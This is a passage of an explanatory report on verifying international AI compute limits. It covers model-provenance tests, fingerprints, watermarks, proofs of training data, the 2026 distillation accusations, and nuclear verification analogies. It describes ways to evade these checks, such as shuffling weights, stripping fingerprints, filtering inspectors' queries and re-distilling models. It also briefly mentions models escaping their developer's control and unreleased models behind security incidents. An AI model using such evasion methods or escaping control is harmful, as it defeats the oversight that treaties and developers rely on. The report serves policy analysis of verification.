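The type of chip was also in dispute. DeepSeek had a motive to conceal any H100s, since nobody could legally sell them in China. The best evidence for its account was V3's design. As Allen explains, many of the model's features suit chips with slow links, so DeepSeek very probably used a lot of H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone. This doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company, and some Chinese news reports claimed that DeepSeek used them to train R1.

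To go further, outsiders would have needed purchase records, the cluster's logs or an inspection of the servers. Purchase records are chip records, and even they can be falsified. Allen cites a report that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection.

A similar question arose over DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. But *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter by zerofuturetech and a much weaker source, says that the technical paper never names the hardware for the main training run and that it was almost certainly Nvidia's. According to the newsletter, the paper does document running the finished model on both companies' chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a separate project that gave V4-Pro further training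 on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. That makes training on Chinese hardware more plausible, but neither the project nor the model's count of 1.6 trillion parameters shows which chips DeepSeek used for the original run.

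## Tracing which data and models a finished model came from

Test scores couldn't show whether DeepSeek had taken part of V3's ability from another company's model. Researchers have better ways to answer that kind of question, using the traces that one model or data set leaves in another. An agreement might raise four questions about a model's provenance:

- Is it a descendant of a permitted model? Governments that banned large new training runs might still let companies fine-tune existing models (train them a little further). A violator could then pass off a new model as a fine-tuned old one.
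- Did its developer train it from scratch? If so, somebody carried out a full training run somewhere.
- Did its developer distill it from a stronger model? That could explain a high test score without a large run.
- Did its developer really use the declared data? Inspectors need the amount of data to calculate training compute.

### Comparing two models' weights

Developers start training from random weights. Two models with different random starts end up with different internal arrangements, even if they learn from the same data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute one number. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, a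 shuffled copy of one should resemble the other about as closely as the original does. The test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units many times, and measure how similar each shuffled copy is to B.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (1 + number of copies).

A low p means that unrelated models would rarely look so alike by chance. With 99 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.01. A faster version, which can give far lower p-values, pairs each hidden unit in A with the most similar one in B and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models.

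Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version of the test gave p-values as low as about 10^-308, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. One of the models, Llemma, had 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5 percent as many as were originally used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test did not flag as related two models that the researchers trained in the same way on the same data from different random starts.

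False alarms are therefore a much smaller problem here than in a search for buildings. If inspectors compared a suspect model with 1,000 permitted models and counted only p-values below one in a million as matches, their chance of a false match would be about 0.1 percent.

A violator can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed another test to handle this. It uses two sets of weights in each layer that a violator has to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working, so shuffling doesn't hide the match. This test separated the related and unrelated pairs just as cleanly. It also recognized a fine-tuned Llama 2 after the researchers retrained a large part of any one of its 32 layers from scratch. But it has no mathematical guarantee, since nobody can list every way to disguise a model.

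Both tests classify a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher because it starts from its own randomly initialized weights. Inspectors who used only these tests could not distinguish it from any other model trained from scratch.

### Tests that need only answers

A developer may let inspectors query a model without handing over its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares a model's outputs with those of its supposed parent, using unrelated models as a baseline for similarity. In trials on more than 600 models, the method identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its matches were correct. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters. A larger share of matches would be wrong in a search where few of the models tested came from the supposed parent.

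*Stemma* (2026), a more recent method, also needs only text from the suspect model, but inspectors must have the parent model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, for example by filtering out the inspectors' questions, which a government violating a treaty would have a strong reason to do.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the order in which the parent model saw its training data. Models tend to retain recent data better than older data, and their descendants inherit this pattern. An unrelated model would match a random order only by chance, so the test gives exact p-values. A developer who won't disclose all its data could disclose just the order of its Wikipedia articles. However, the tester needs either a lot of text from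 the suspect model or several retrained models.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods pick the most similar model from a list of candidates. If the real parent is a secret model, it won't be on the list, and the method will pick the wrong model.

### Deliberate fingerprints

A developer can make its model easier to recognize by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. Models built from it may then give the same answer, but further training can erase this fingerprint. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several such fingerprints by fine-tuning the models for two passes over data sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One older fingerprint disappeared completely and another became unreliable. The paper's own fingerprint held up better and still worked almost every time after the researchers merged the model with another. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*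 (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two data sets, and the fingerprints also survived rounding the weights to save memory.

Those changes are fairly light, far short of Llemma's 750 billion tokens, and nobody in these trials knew the scheme and tried to defeat it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a fine-tuning method designed to remove planted fingerprints while keeping the model useful. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that completely bypass most existing schemes. Fingerprints may be good enough to catch a company that carelessly breaks a license, but treaty negotiators would have to assume that a government trying to evade them has expert help.

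Fingerprints also work only for tracing models derived from a fingerprinted model, so they can't be used to trace a model that a violator trains from scratch at a hidden site.

### Watermarks and distillation

A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly change how often a model chooses certain words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored words. If another developer trains a model on this text, the new model picks up some of the same bias, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites earlier experiments that detected this bias with p-values below 10^-30, even when the testers used prompts that weren't in the new model's training data.

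*TextSeal* (2026) trained small student models on a teacher's worked solutions. The researchers then showed each student the solutions and recorded its top guess for every next token. They left out favored tokens that already appeared in the text, because a student could copy those. They easily detected all three watermarks they tried. The students' accuracy rose from 64.5 percent before distillation to 81.0 percent with the TextSeal watermark and 78.8 percent with no watermark, so a company copying the text would not see a drop in quality that might alert it to the watermark.

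*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes an even less direct route, in which the teacher only scores the student's answers and the student never sees the teacher's text. The student still acquired the watermark, which remained detectable after continued training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further. Commercial products now use watermarks too. The paper cites an August 2026 Anthropic post explaining how Claude's text watermark works.

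A student model can carry its teacher's watermark even if its developer never queried the teacher, because the developer may have trained it on watermarked text from the web. That would probably leave a weaker trace than querying the teacher directly.

Without a watermark, the evidence is less clear. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) picks the most likely teacher from four candidates by comparing the student with the same model before distillation. Inspectors might not have that earlier version. The paper also warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another, so several candidates could be partly right. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data.

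### Proofs of training data

A cooperative developer can preserve evidence while training is under way. Shavit's scheme relies on the developer's transcript of the run, including saved snapshots of the weights, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how inspectors might check one. They call a method that proves which data produced a model a "Proof-of-Training-Data". Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so inspectors use cheaper checks:

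- A model briefly memorizes what it has just seen. Inspectors measure this as the average loss on text kept out of training, minus the loss on a piece of training text. The figure normally jumps at the first snapshot after the model sees the text and then fades. If there is no jump, the developer probably didn't train on that text at that point.
- The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data set. Changing a single character of the data changes both, so a cheat can't work backward from the finished weights to an innocent-looking data set.
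- Inspectors re-run a few stretches of training between snapshots and check that they arrive at nearly the same weights.

Checking memorization on 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any re-running. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 H100s could finish these checks in about four days.

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of cheating with GPT-2, a small language model. The checks exposed a transcript spliced from two runs, snapshots not produced by training, and runs that skipped part of the declared data.

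Secretly adding data matters most for a limit on compute, because training on each extra token uses more compute. The memorization check can't find data that inspectors don't know about. But when the researchers added 50 percent more text, or 5 percent computer code, to one stretch of the run, the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running the stretch confirmed the problem. They admit that their checks would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches.

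These experiments fall well short of what a treaty would need. By the 6ND rule, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less than the 10^22 FLOP above which the draft treaty would require approval. The memorization effect did get clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion parameters. A more basic problem is that the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which generates its data during the run. This was a small gap in 2023, but today's reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also need the developer's confidential data and code, and hardware able to reproduce parts of the run.

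### The 2026 distillation accusations

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

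The published evidence is mainly about accounts and traffic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a detailed article on the advisory, describes groups of accounts with similar payment details, shared premium subscriptions, and resellers that hid where requests came from. Some users sent up to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SecureWorld mentions no test of the accused companies' models.

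Earlier accusations rested on similar records. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

Such logs can show who asked for what, but not whether the answers ended up in a particular model's training data. The agencies may have unpublished intelligence about that step. Their advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. DeepSeek had also released the original V3 and R1 before most of the listed models existed, so much of the list could apply only to later versions. The list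 therefore does little to explain how DeepSeek trained the original V3 so cheaply.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did claim to have evidence from the models themselves. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes him as saying that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The research on radioactivity makes this plausible, but he named no companies and gave no technical evidence. MeriTalk describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as open-source, so American companies could test it for their own watermarks and publish the p-values. Outsiders would need the secret keys to repeat the test, but releasing the keys would also help anyone trying to remove or forge the watermarks. A neutral laboratory could hold the keys and repeat the test instead.

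Chinese officials rejected the accusations without answering them in detail. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance but had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, defended distillation as common practice, said that American companies distill Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, found no public point-by-point rebuttal from the ministry or the companies.

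Moonshot had denied an earlier White House accusation about Kimi K3. The company attributed the model's performance to original changes in its architecture, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

The two governments also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Caixin Global (2026) cites a Chinese compliance specialist who says neither country's law clearly defines the practice. The same article describes a July letter from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urging officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized copying. An agreement that restricted distillation would first have to define it.

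### Proving a violation from a model's ancestry

Provenance tests are most useful for catching false declarations. Suppose a company says its new model is a lightly fine-tuned version of a permitted one. If the weights show no relation to the permitted model, inspectors have good reason to reject the claim and demand the training records, without estimating how much compute the training used.

Even if the weights match, the company could still have broken the limit. By the 6ND rule, Llemma's 750 billion extra tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty would have required approval for a run of that size, and if one company had done all the extra training, it would have exceeded the European Commission's one-third limit for modifications. Zhu and colleagues' fast test detects a shared random start however much training follows, so it gave the same p-value for Llemma as for Vicuna, a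 chatbot made from Llama 2 with far less additional training. The test also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

A match between two models doesn't show where the training took place. DW reports that the White House's science adviser said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had probably trained Kimi K3 by accessing them in Thailand. Nobody could learn that from the model's weights. Finding it out would require information about the chips, such as purchase records, or a source inside the company.

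Inspectors also cannot tell from a model who ordered its training. The September advisory says that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. Because a treaty binds governments, inspectors might need to establish whether a company had acted on its own, which would require documents, intercepted messages or witnesses.

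## Whether evidence found after training comes in time

Test scores, watermarks and weight comparisons require a finished model, so inspectors who rely on them learn of a forbidden training run only after it is over. Whether that is too late depends on what the violator gains from the model and whether other countries can still take that gain away. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades.

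### How nuclear inspectors define "in time"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear programs aren't diverting material to weapons. It starts from the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the country has already prepared everything else, including the factories and the bomb's other components. The IAEA's target time for detecting a diversion roughly matches the conversion time.

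| Diverted material | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

These targets come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. They apply to countries where the agency hasn't yet concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

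By this standard, timely detection means finding the diversion before the country can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA doesn't always meet it. Its detection target for metal is at least three times the conversion time, so a country could finish the weapon parts before inspectors noticed anything missing. The think tank FDD (2017) notes that in practice the IAEA gives more weight to whether a bomb's worth of material is missing than to how quickly it would detect the loss. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes wide disagreement about how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors need.

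Arms control between countries that already have nuclear weapons has used a looser standard. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, a US negotiator in the 1980s. Nitze asked only that his side detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit". Under this standard, evidence can arrive after the violation is complete, as long as the violator has not yet benefited.

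For AI, the counterpart of conversion time is the time a cluster needs to reach the agreement's limit. At the speeds used earlier, 10,000 H100s need three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a month to reach 10^25 and nearly ten months to reach 10^26. Inspectors following the IAEA's approach would have to check a cluster of that size every few days if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, but only once or twice a year if it were 10^26.

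### The signals in order

The earlier example was a 100 MW data center with about 50,000 H100s, due to open in January 2030. The table shows when each kind of evidence would appear if the owner began a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP as soon as the data center opened.

| Date | Event | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to January 2028 | Owner orders transformers | Suppliers' records |
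| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Construction begins | Satellite images |
| Around October 2029 | Building looks finished | Satellite images |
| Early January 2030 | Chips start running | Electricity records, thermal images |
| Six days later | Run reaches 10^25 FLOP | Meters and monitors inside the site |
| From then on | Owner uses the model internally | Employees, spies |
| Months later, or never | Owner releases the model | Tests of the model |

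The inspectors have years between the first transformer order and the start of training, but training itself takes only six days. A utility that reviewed its large customers once a month would probably not notice the new load until the run was over.

The early evidence is also the weakest, so inspectors who wait for strong evidence lose the time to act on it. An electrical transformer could be for a factory, and a half-built hall could be a warehouse, whereas a finished model with suspicious abilities is at least known to be an AI model.

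Orders and construction give warning only once per site. If the same owner starts a second run there in March 2030, the only warning is the run itself. The same is true of a forbidden run at a data center inspectors have known about for years, and largely true of one in a converted factory.

Daley therefore wants chips to provide evidence of their work during a run, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs. Both would help at known sites, though six days is very little time for two governments to settle a challenge. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the same site would give them about two months.

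### Why a finished model can't be taken back

Daley writes that an agreement that detects a run only after its owner has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Copying makes the violation very hard to reverse. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A country that surrenders a model's weights may have kept a copy, which it could not do with 8 kg of plutonium.

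Inspectors can watch a technician destroy a disk, but nobody can prove that no other copy of the model exists. Harack and colleagues describe the same problem with a government's records, where opening one system to inspectors doesn't rule out a secret second one. They think strict control over how developers create models could prevent copying. That might work in a data center where inspectors had monitored every cable from the first day of training, but not at a hidden site that they found only after training.

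Running a copy also takes little hardware. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them can hold a trillion-weight model with some room to spare. MIRI's draft agreement lets a cluster that small go unregistered. A violator that lost all its large data centers might therefore still be able to run the model legally, unless governments also adopted the memory limit MIRI later proposed.

Other countries can still prevent some of the harm at that point. A cluster of 16 H100s can do only a limited amount of work, and a government that wanted a thousand such clusters to automate its research would need 16,000 H100s and about 21 MW of power. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large. If other countries shut it down, the violator keeps the model but loses much of its ability to use it.

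It would also keep what its researchers had learned. A team that has done a large run knows which methods worked and could repeat the run more cheaply. Before surrendering the model, the team could also distill it into a new one with unrelated weights, which the ancestry tests would not connect to the original.

### Models that outsiders never get to test

Evidence found after training is available only if someone can eventually examine the model. If a company or ministry keeps the model in-house, inspectors cannot compare its weights or query it, so they cannot use any of the methods for estimating compute or tracing the model's ancestry.

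This is already a practical issue. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

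The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence that unreleased models can be very capable. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's worst security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

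Outsiders therefore learned about these models because employees talked, the companies publicized their results, and some of the models caused damage. A government hiding a violation wouldn't publicize its model's results, and it would try to hire people who don't talk to reporters. Its model might still cause damage, but investigators would then have to show that an unknown model was responsible and that its developer had used more than the permitted compute to train it.

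If companies do start keeping their best models to themselves, inspectors will also find it harder to tell when a developer's behavior is unusual. A leading developer that spends a year training and releases nothing looks odd today, but it would look normal if every developer did the same for safety reasons. Mills describes an option in which companies let customers use the strongest models only through products for particular fields, such as mathematics. Inspectors could test those products, but they would see only what the company had chosen to expose.

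Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous models would also have to cover training, because some dangers, such as a model speeding up AI research or escaping its developer's control, don't depend on release.

### When late detection still deters

Late evidence can still prevent violations if governments expect it to lead to punishment. The IAEA lists deterrence among the aims of its own inspections, though it relies on the risk of early detection. In the simplest model, cheating fails to pay when

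p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L is the penalty, and G is the gain that the violator secures before detection.

Evidence found after training can still come in time if the gain from a violation builds slowly. As an illustration, suppose that a secretly trained model is worth $1 billion a month to the government that owns it, and that other countries have a 60 percent chance of finding out and would respond with sanctions costing that government $40 billion. The expected penalty is $24 billion, so the violation doesn't pay as long as the evidence arrives within 24 months of the end of training. Leaks, purchase records or tests of a released model could easily provide evidence in that time.

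Now suppose the finished model is worth $1 trillion the day training ends, perhaps because its owner can use it to disable other countries' defenses. Evidence that arrives a day later comes too late to prevent any of that gain. With a 60 percent chance of detection, deterring the owner would take a penalty of more than $1.67 trillion, about 42 times the sanctions in the slow case. The model might also help its owner withstand the punishment, which would make the real penalty smaller.

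The simple condition is too optimistic, because it gives a violator who is never caught the same gain as one who is. In the slow case, a violator who escapes detection goes on earning $1 billion a month. If F is the total gain of a violator who is never caught, the condition becomes

p × L > p × G + (1 − p) × F

The table shows the probability of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable, with the same $40 billion penalty. In the slow case, F is five years of gains, or $60 billion.

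| When inspectors find the violation | Gain of $1 billion a month | Gain of $1 trillion when training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | 60% | 96% |
| 6 months after | 64% | Certain detection isn't enough |
| 24 months after | 79% | Certain detection isn't enough |
| 40 months after | Certain detection isn't enough | Certain detection isn't enough |

When the gain from a violation builds slowly, exposing more violations can matter more than exposing them sooner. A method that exposes 85 percent of violations after two years would deter this government, but one that exposes 55 percent after six months would not.

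When a violation would bring a decisive gain, inspectors have to be almost certain of finding it before training ends. By comparison, the IAEA counts a 90 percent chance of detection as "high" when it plans its checks of nuclear material. A larger penalty would lower the required chance of detection, but even a $360 billion penalty would lower it only to about 74 percent.

Real governments don't know these numbers, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Governments also disagree about which case describes AI. Daley thinks the United States and China would accept mutual monitoring only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, since a country that thought its lead was about to become decisive would have no reason to reveal it. If Daley is right, agreements are most likely among countries that believe in the slow case. But a government could change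 its mind as AI improved, and it would have a much stronger reason to cheat if it came to believe in the decisive case.

### How the 1963 test ban avoided the problem

For more than sixty years, nuclear test bans have relied on evidence that appears after a test, such as seismograph readings and, for tests in the atmosphere, radioactive debris that other countries can collect. In the early 1960s, the surest way to tell an underground test from an earthquake was to send people to the site.

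The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how many such visits to allow. In August 1960, according to TIME's chronology, the Soviets offered three inspections, while the United States suggested 20. The next year the Soviets withdrew the offer and accused the West of wanting to send spies. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy on December 19, 1962. By February 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections and the Soviets would accept two or three.

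Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* supports this reading, because it records that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

According to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspections, and the two sides agreed after 12 days of talks in Moscow. Testing then moved underground, and the reference publisher EBSCO notes that underground tests became more frequent.

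Governments could make a similar deal about AI by banning only data centers large enough for satellites to find. They could probably agree on the ban quickly and verify it without entering any buildings, but it would give developers a strong incentive to train at smaller sites.

The later Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, shows how hard it is to enforce a numerical limit with remote evidence. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The dispute was about the size of the Soviet tests, since everybody knew they were taking place. Inspectors using a model's test scores to judge whether its developer had used more than 10^25 FLOP would face much the same argument.

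### What test monitors can settle today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it haven't. Its organization, the CTBTO, already runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities. CTBTO (2026) says that the network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

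North Korea's case shows the limits of finding out about a nuclear test only after it happens. Monitoring promptly alerted other countries to each test, and they imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has its nuclear weapons.

Smaller explosions are harder to identify. On February 6, 2026, an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, more than five and a half years earlier. The CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and said it couldn't confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

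*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal. The signal had a feature typical of explosions, but earthquakes can produce it too, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

The American official said that China had muffled the test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report on the technique. According to the report, the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller, and the expected reduction in hard rock, where China has tested before, is 20- to 40-fold. A 300-ton explosion in hard rock would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Near known test sites, seismologists can compare a signal with old recordings and may detect explosions of a few tons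 or less, so they might still detect a muffled test of this size, though they might not know what caused the signal.

Governments are trying to close the gap. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear explosion. In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practiced on-site inspections in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The CTBTO can't carry out real inspections until the treaty is in force.

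China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. The evidence was therefore late and ambiguous, and it led to no agreed finding on which other countries could base a penalty. So for deterrence, p has to be the probability that other governments find the evidence convincing, which may be much lower than the probability that an instrument records something.

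A test ban can work despite this uncertainty because a small test usually brings a small gain. According to the National Academies report, undetected explosions below 100 tons would be useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its designs. Neither kind would transform the position of a country that already has a large arsenal. In AI, by contrast, a training run too small for inspectors to notice gets more valuable as training methods improve.

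Daley also points out that decoupling was a real technique, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban could assume that it would work very well and call any treaty unverifiable, while supporters could stress how hard it would be to carry out. Daley expects the same dispute over compute limits, with opponents citing every imaginable way to hide a run as proof that the agreement is worthless.

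Daley proposes that experts from both sides test the detection methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists from many countries did this for the test ban, but their work took two decades, and Daley doesn't think AI negotiators have that long.

### Which agreements late evidence can support

Evidence found after training works well for rules about releasing models. If an agreement requires outside safety tests before release, an untested model on sale is evidence of a violation, and it appears as soon as the violation happens. Regulators can then order the company to withdraw the product, unless the company has published the weights. Even in that case, they can punish the company to discourage others.

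Evidence found after training can also come in time to enforce rules about how governments and companies use their models. For example, an agreement might limit how much computing power a company devotes to automated AI research. The gain from breaking that limit grows over time, so inspectors who discover a violation after three months can still prevent most of the gain.

Annual limits can also work with some delay in detection. If a country exceeds its training allowance in 2030 and the others find out in 2031, they can reduce its allowance for 2032 or stop observing their own limits. Harack and colleagues note that the country under inspection may even prefer a delay, because older records reveal fewer secrets. It can hand over hashes of its records immediately and let inspectors examine the contents months later. Harack and colleagues also point out that faster checks make cooperation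 more stable, because each side can respond to the other sooner.

A low compute limit can make late evidence useful even when the aim is to prevent a dangerous model. Suppose that such a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the agreement forbids any run above 10^24. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would break the rule in three days but need nearly ten months to train the dangerous model. Inspectors who found the cluster after six months would be too late to prevent the violation but could still stop the model from being finished. The gap between the limit and the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks as training methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would disappear in two years unless governments kept lowering the limit.

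Evidence found after training can't enforce a ban on creating a capability, because the ban has failed once someone has trained the model. Other countries can then only prepare their defenses or try to restrict the model's use. Both MIRI's draft agreement and the AI Futures Project's Plan A aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence for years. To enforce them, inspectors would need to find a secret project while its owner was still collecting chips or building the site, or at the latest during the training run.

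## What nuclear inspectors did when enrichment plants became hard to see

Uranium enrichment is the closest historical case of an activity losing its strong physical signal. In the 1940s, it required enormous buildings and more electricity than a big city used. By the 1960s, engineers could enrich uranium in an ordinary hall, so governments had to find secret plants by other means.

### From diffusion to centrifuges

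Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and weapons use uranium enriched to at least 90 percent. Gaseous diffusion and centrifuge enrichment both start by turning the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In diffusion, compressors push the gas through porous barriers, which the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 cross a little faster. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube, and the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

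Centrifuge plants can be smaller than diffusion plants because they need far fewer stages (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). One diffusion stage separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.004, so reaching weapons grade takes thousands of stages. A centrifuge achieves a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so 30 to 40 stages are enough.

The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Two decades later, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

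Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The table combines this figure with the electricity figures in World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* and the power per square meter that Wood and colleagues give.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
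| Electricity for one bomb | 12.5 GWh | 0.25 GWh |
| Average power for one bomb a year | 1.4 MW | 29 kW |
| Average power for one bomb a month | 17 MW | 340 kW |
| Power per square meter | 10,000 W | 160 W |
| Floor area for one bomb a year | 140 m² | 180 m² |

The floor areas are almost equal, but nobody could fit thousands of diffusion stages into 140 square meters. Real diffusion plants were huge and produced far more than one bomb's worth. The one in Paducah, Kentucky, drew up to 3,040 MW, enough for about 2,000 bombs a year at the efficiency in the table. Centrifuges made it practical to build plants small enough for a government to hide.

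A centrifuge hall uses about as much power per square meter as a restaurant, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. Air sampling is little better because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leak very little gas. According to Wood and colleagues, this makes a plant undetectable from more than a few kilometers away.

### What inspectors use instead

The IAEA's basic method is accounting. Countries declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and keep the declared plants under surveillance (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). This works badly if a country has an undeclared plant. Iraq began a secret centrifuge program in 1987 and had tested a centrifuge by the start of the Gulf War in January 1991. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

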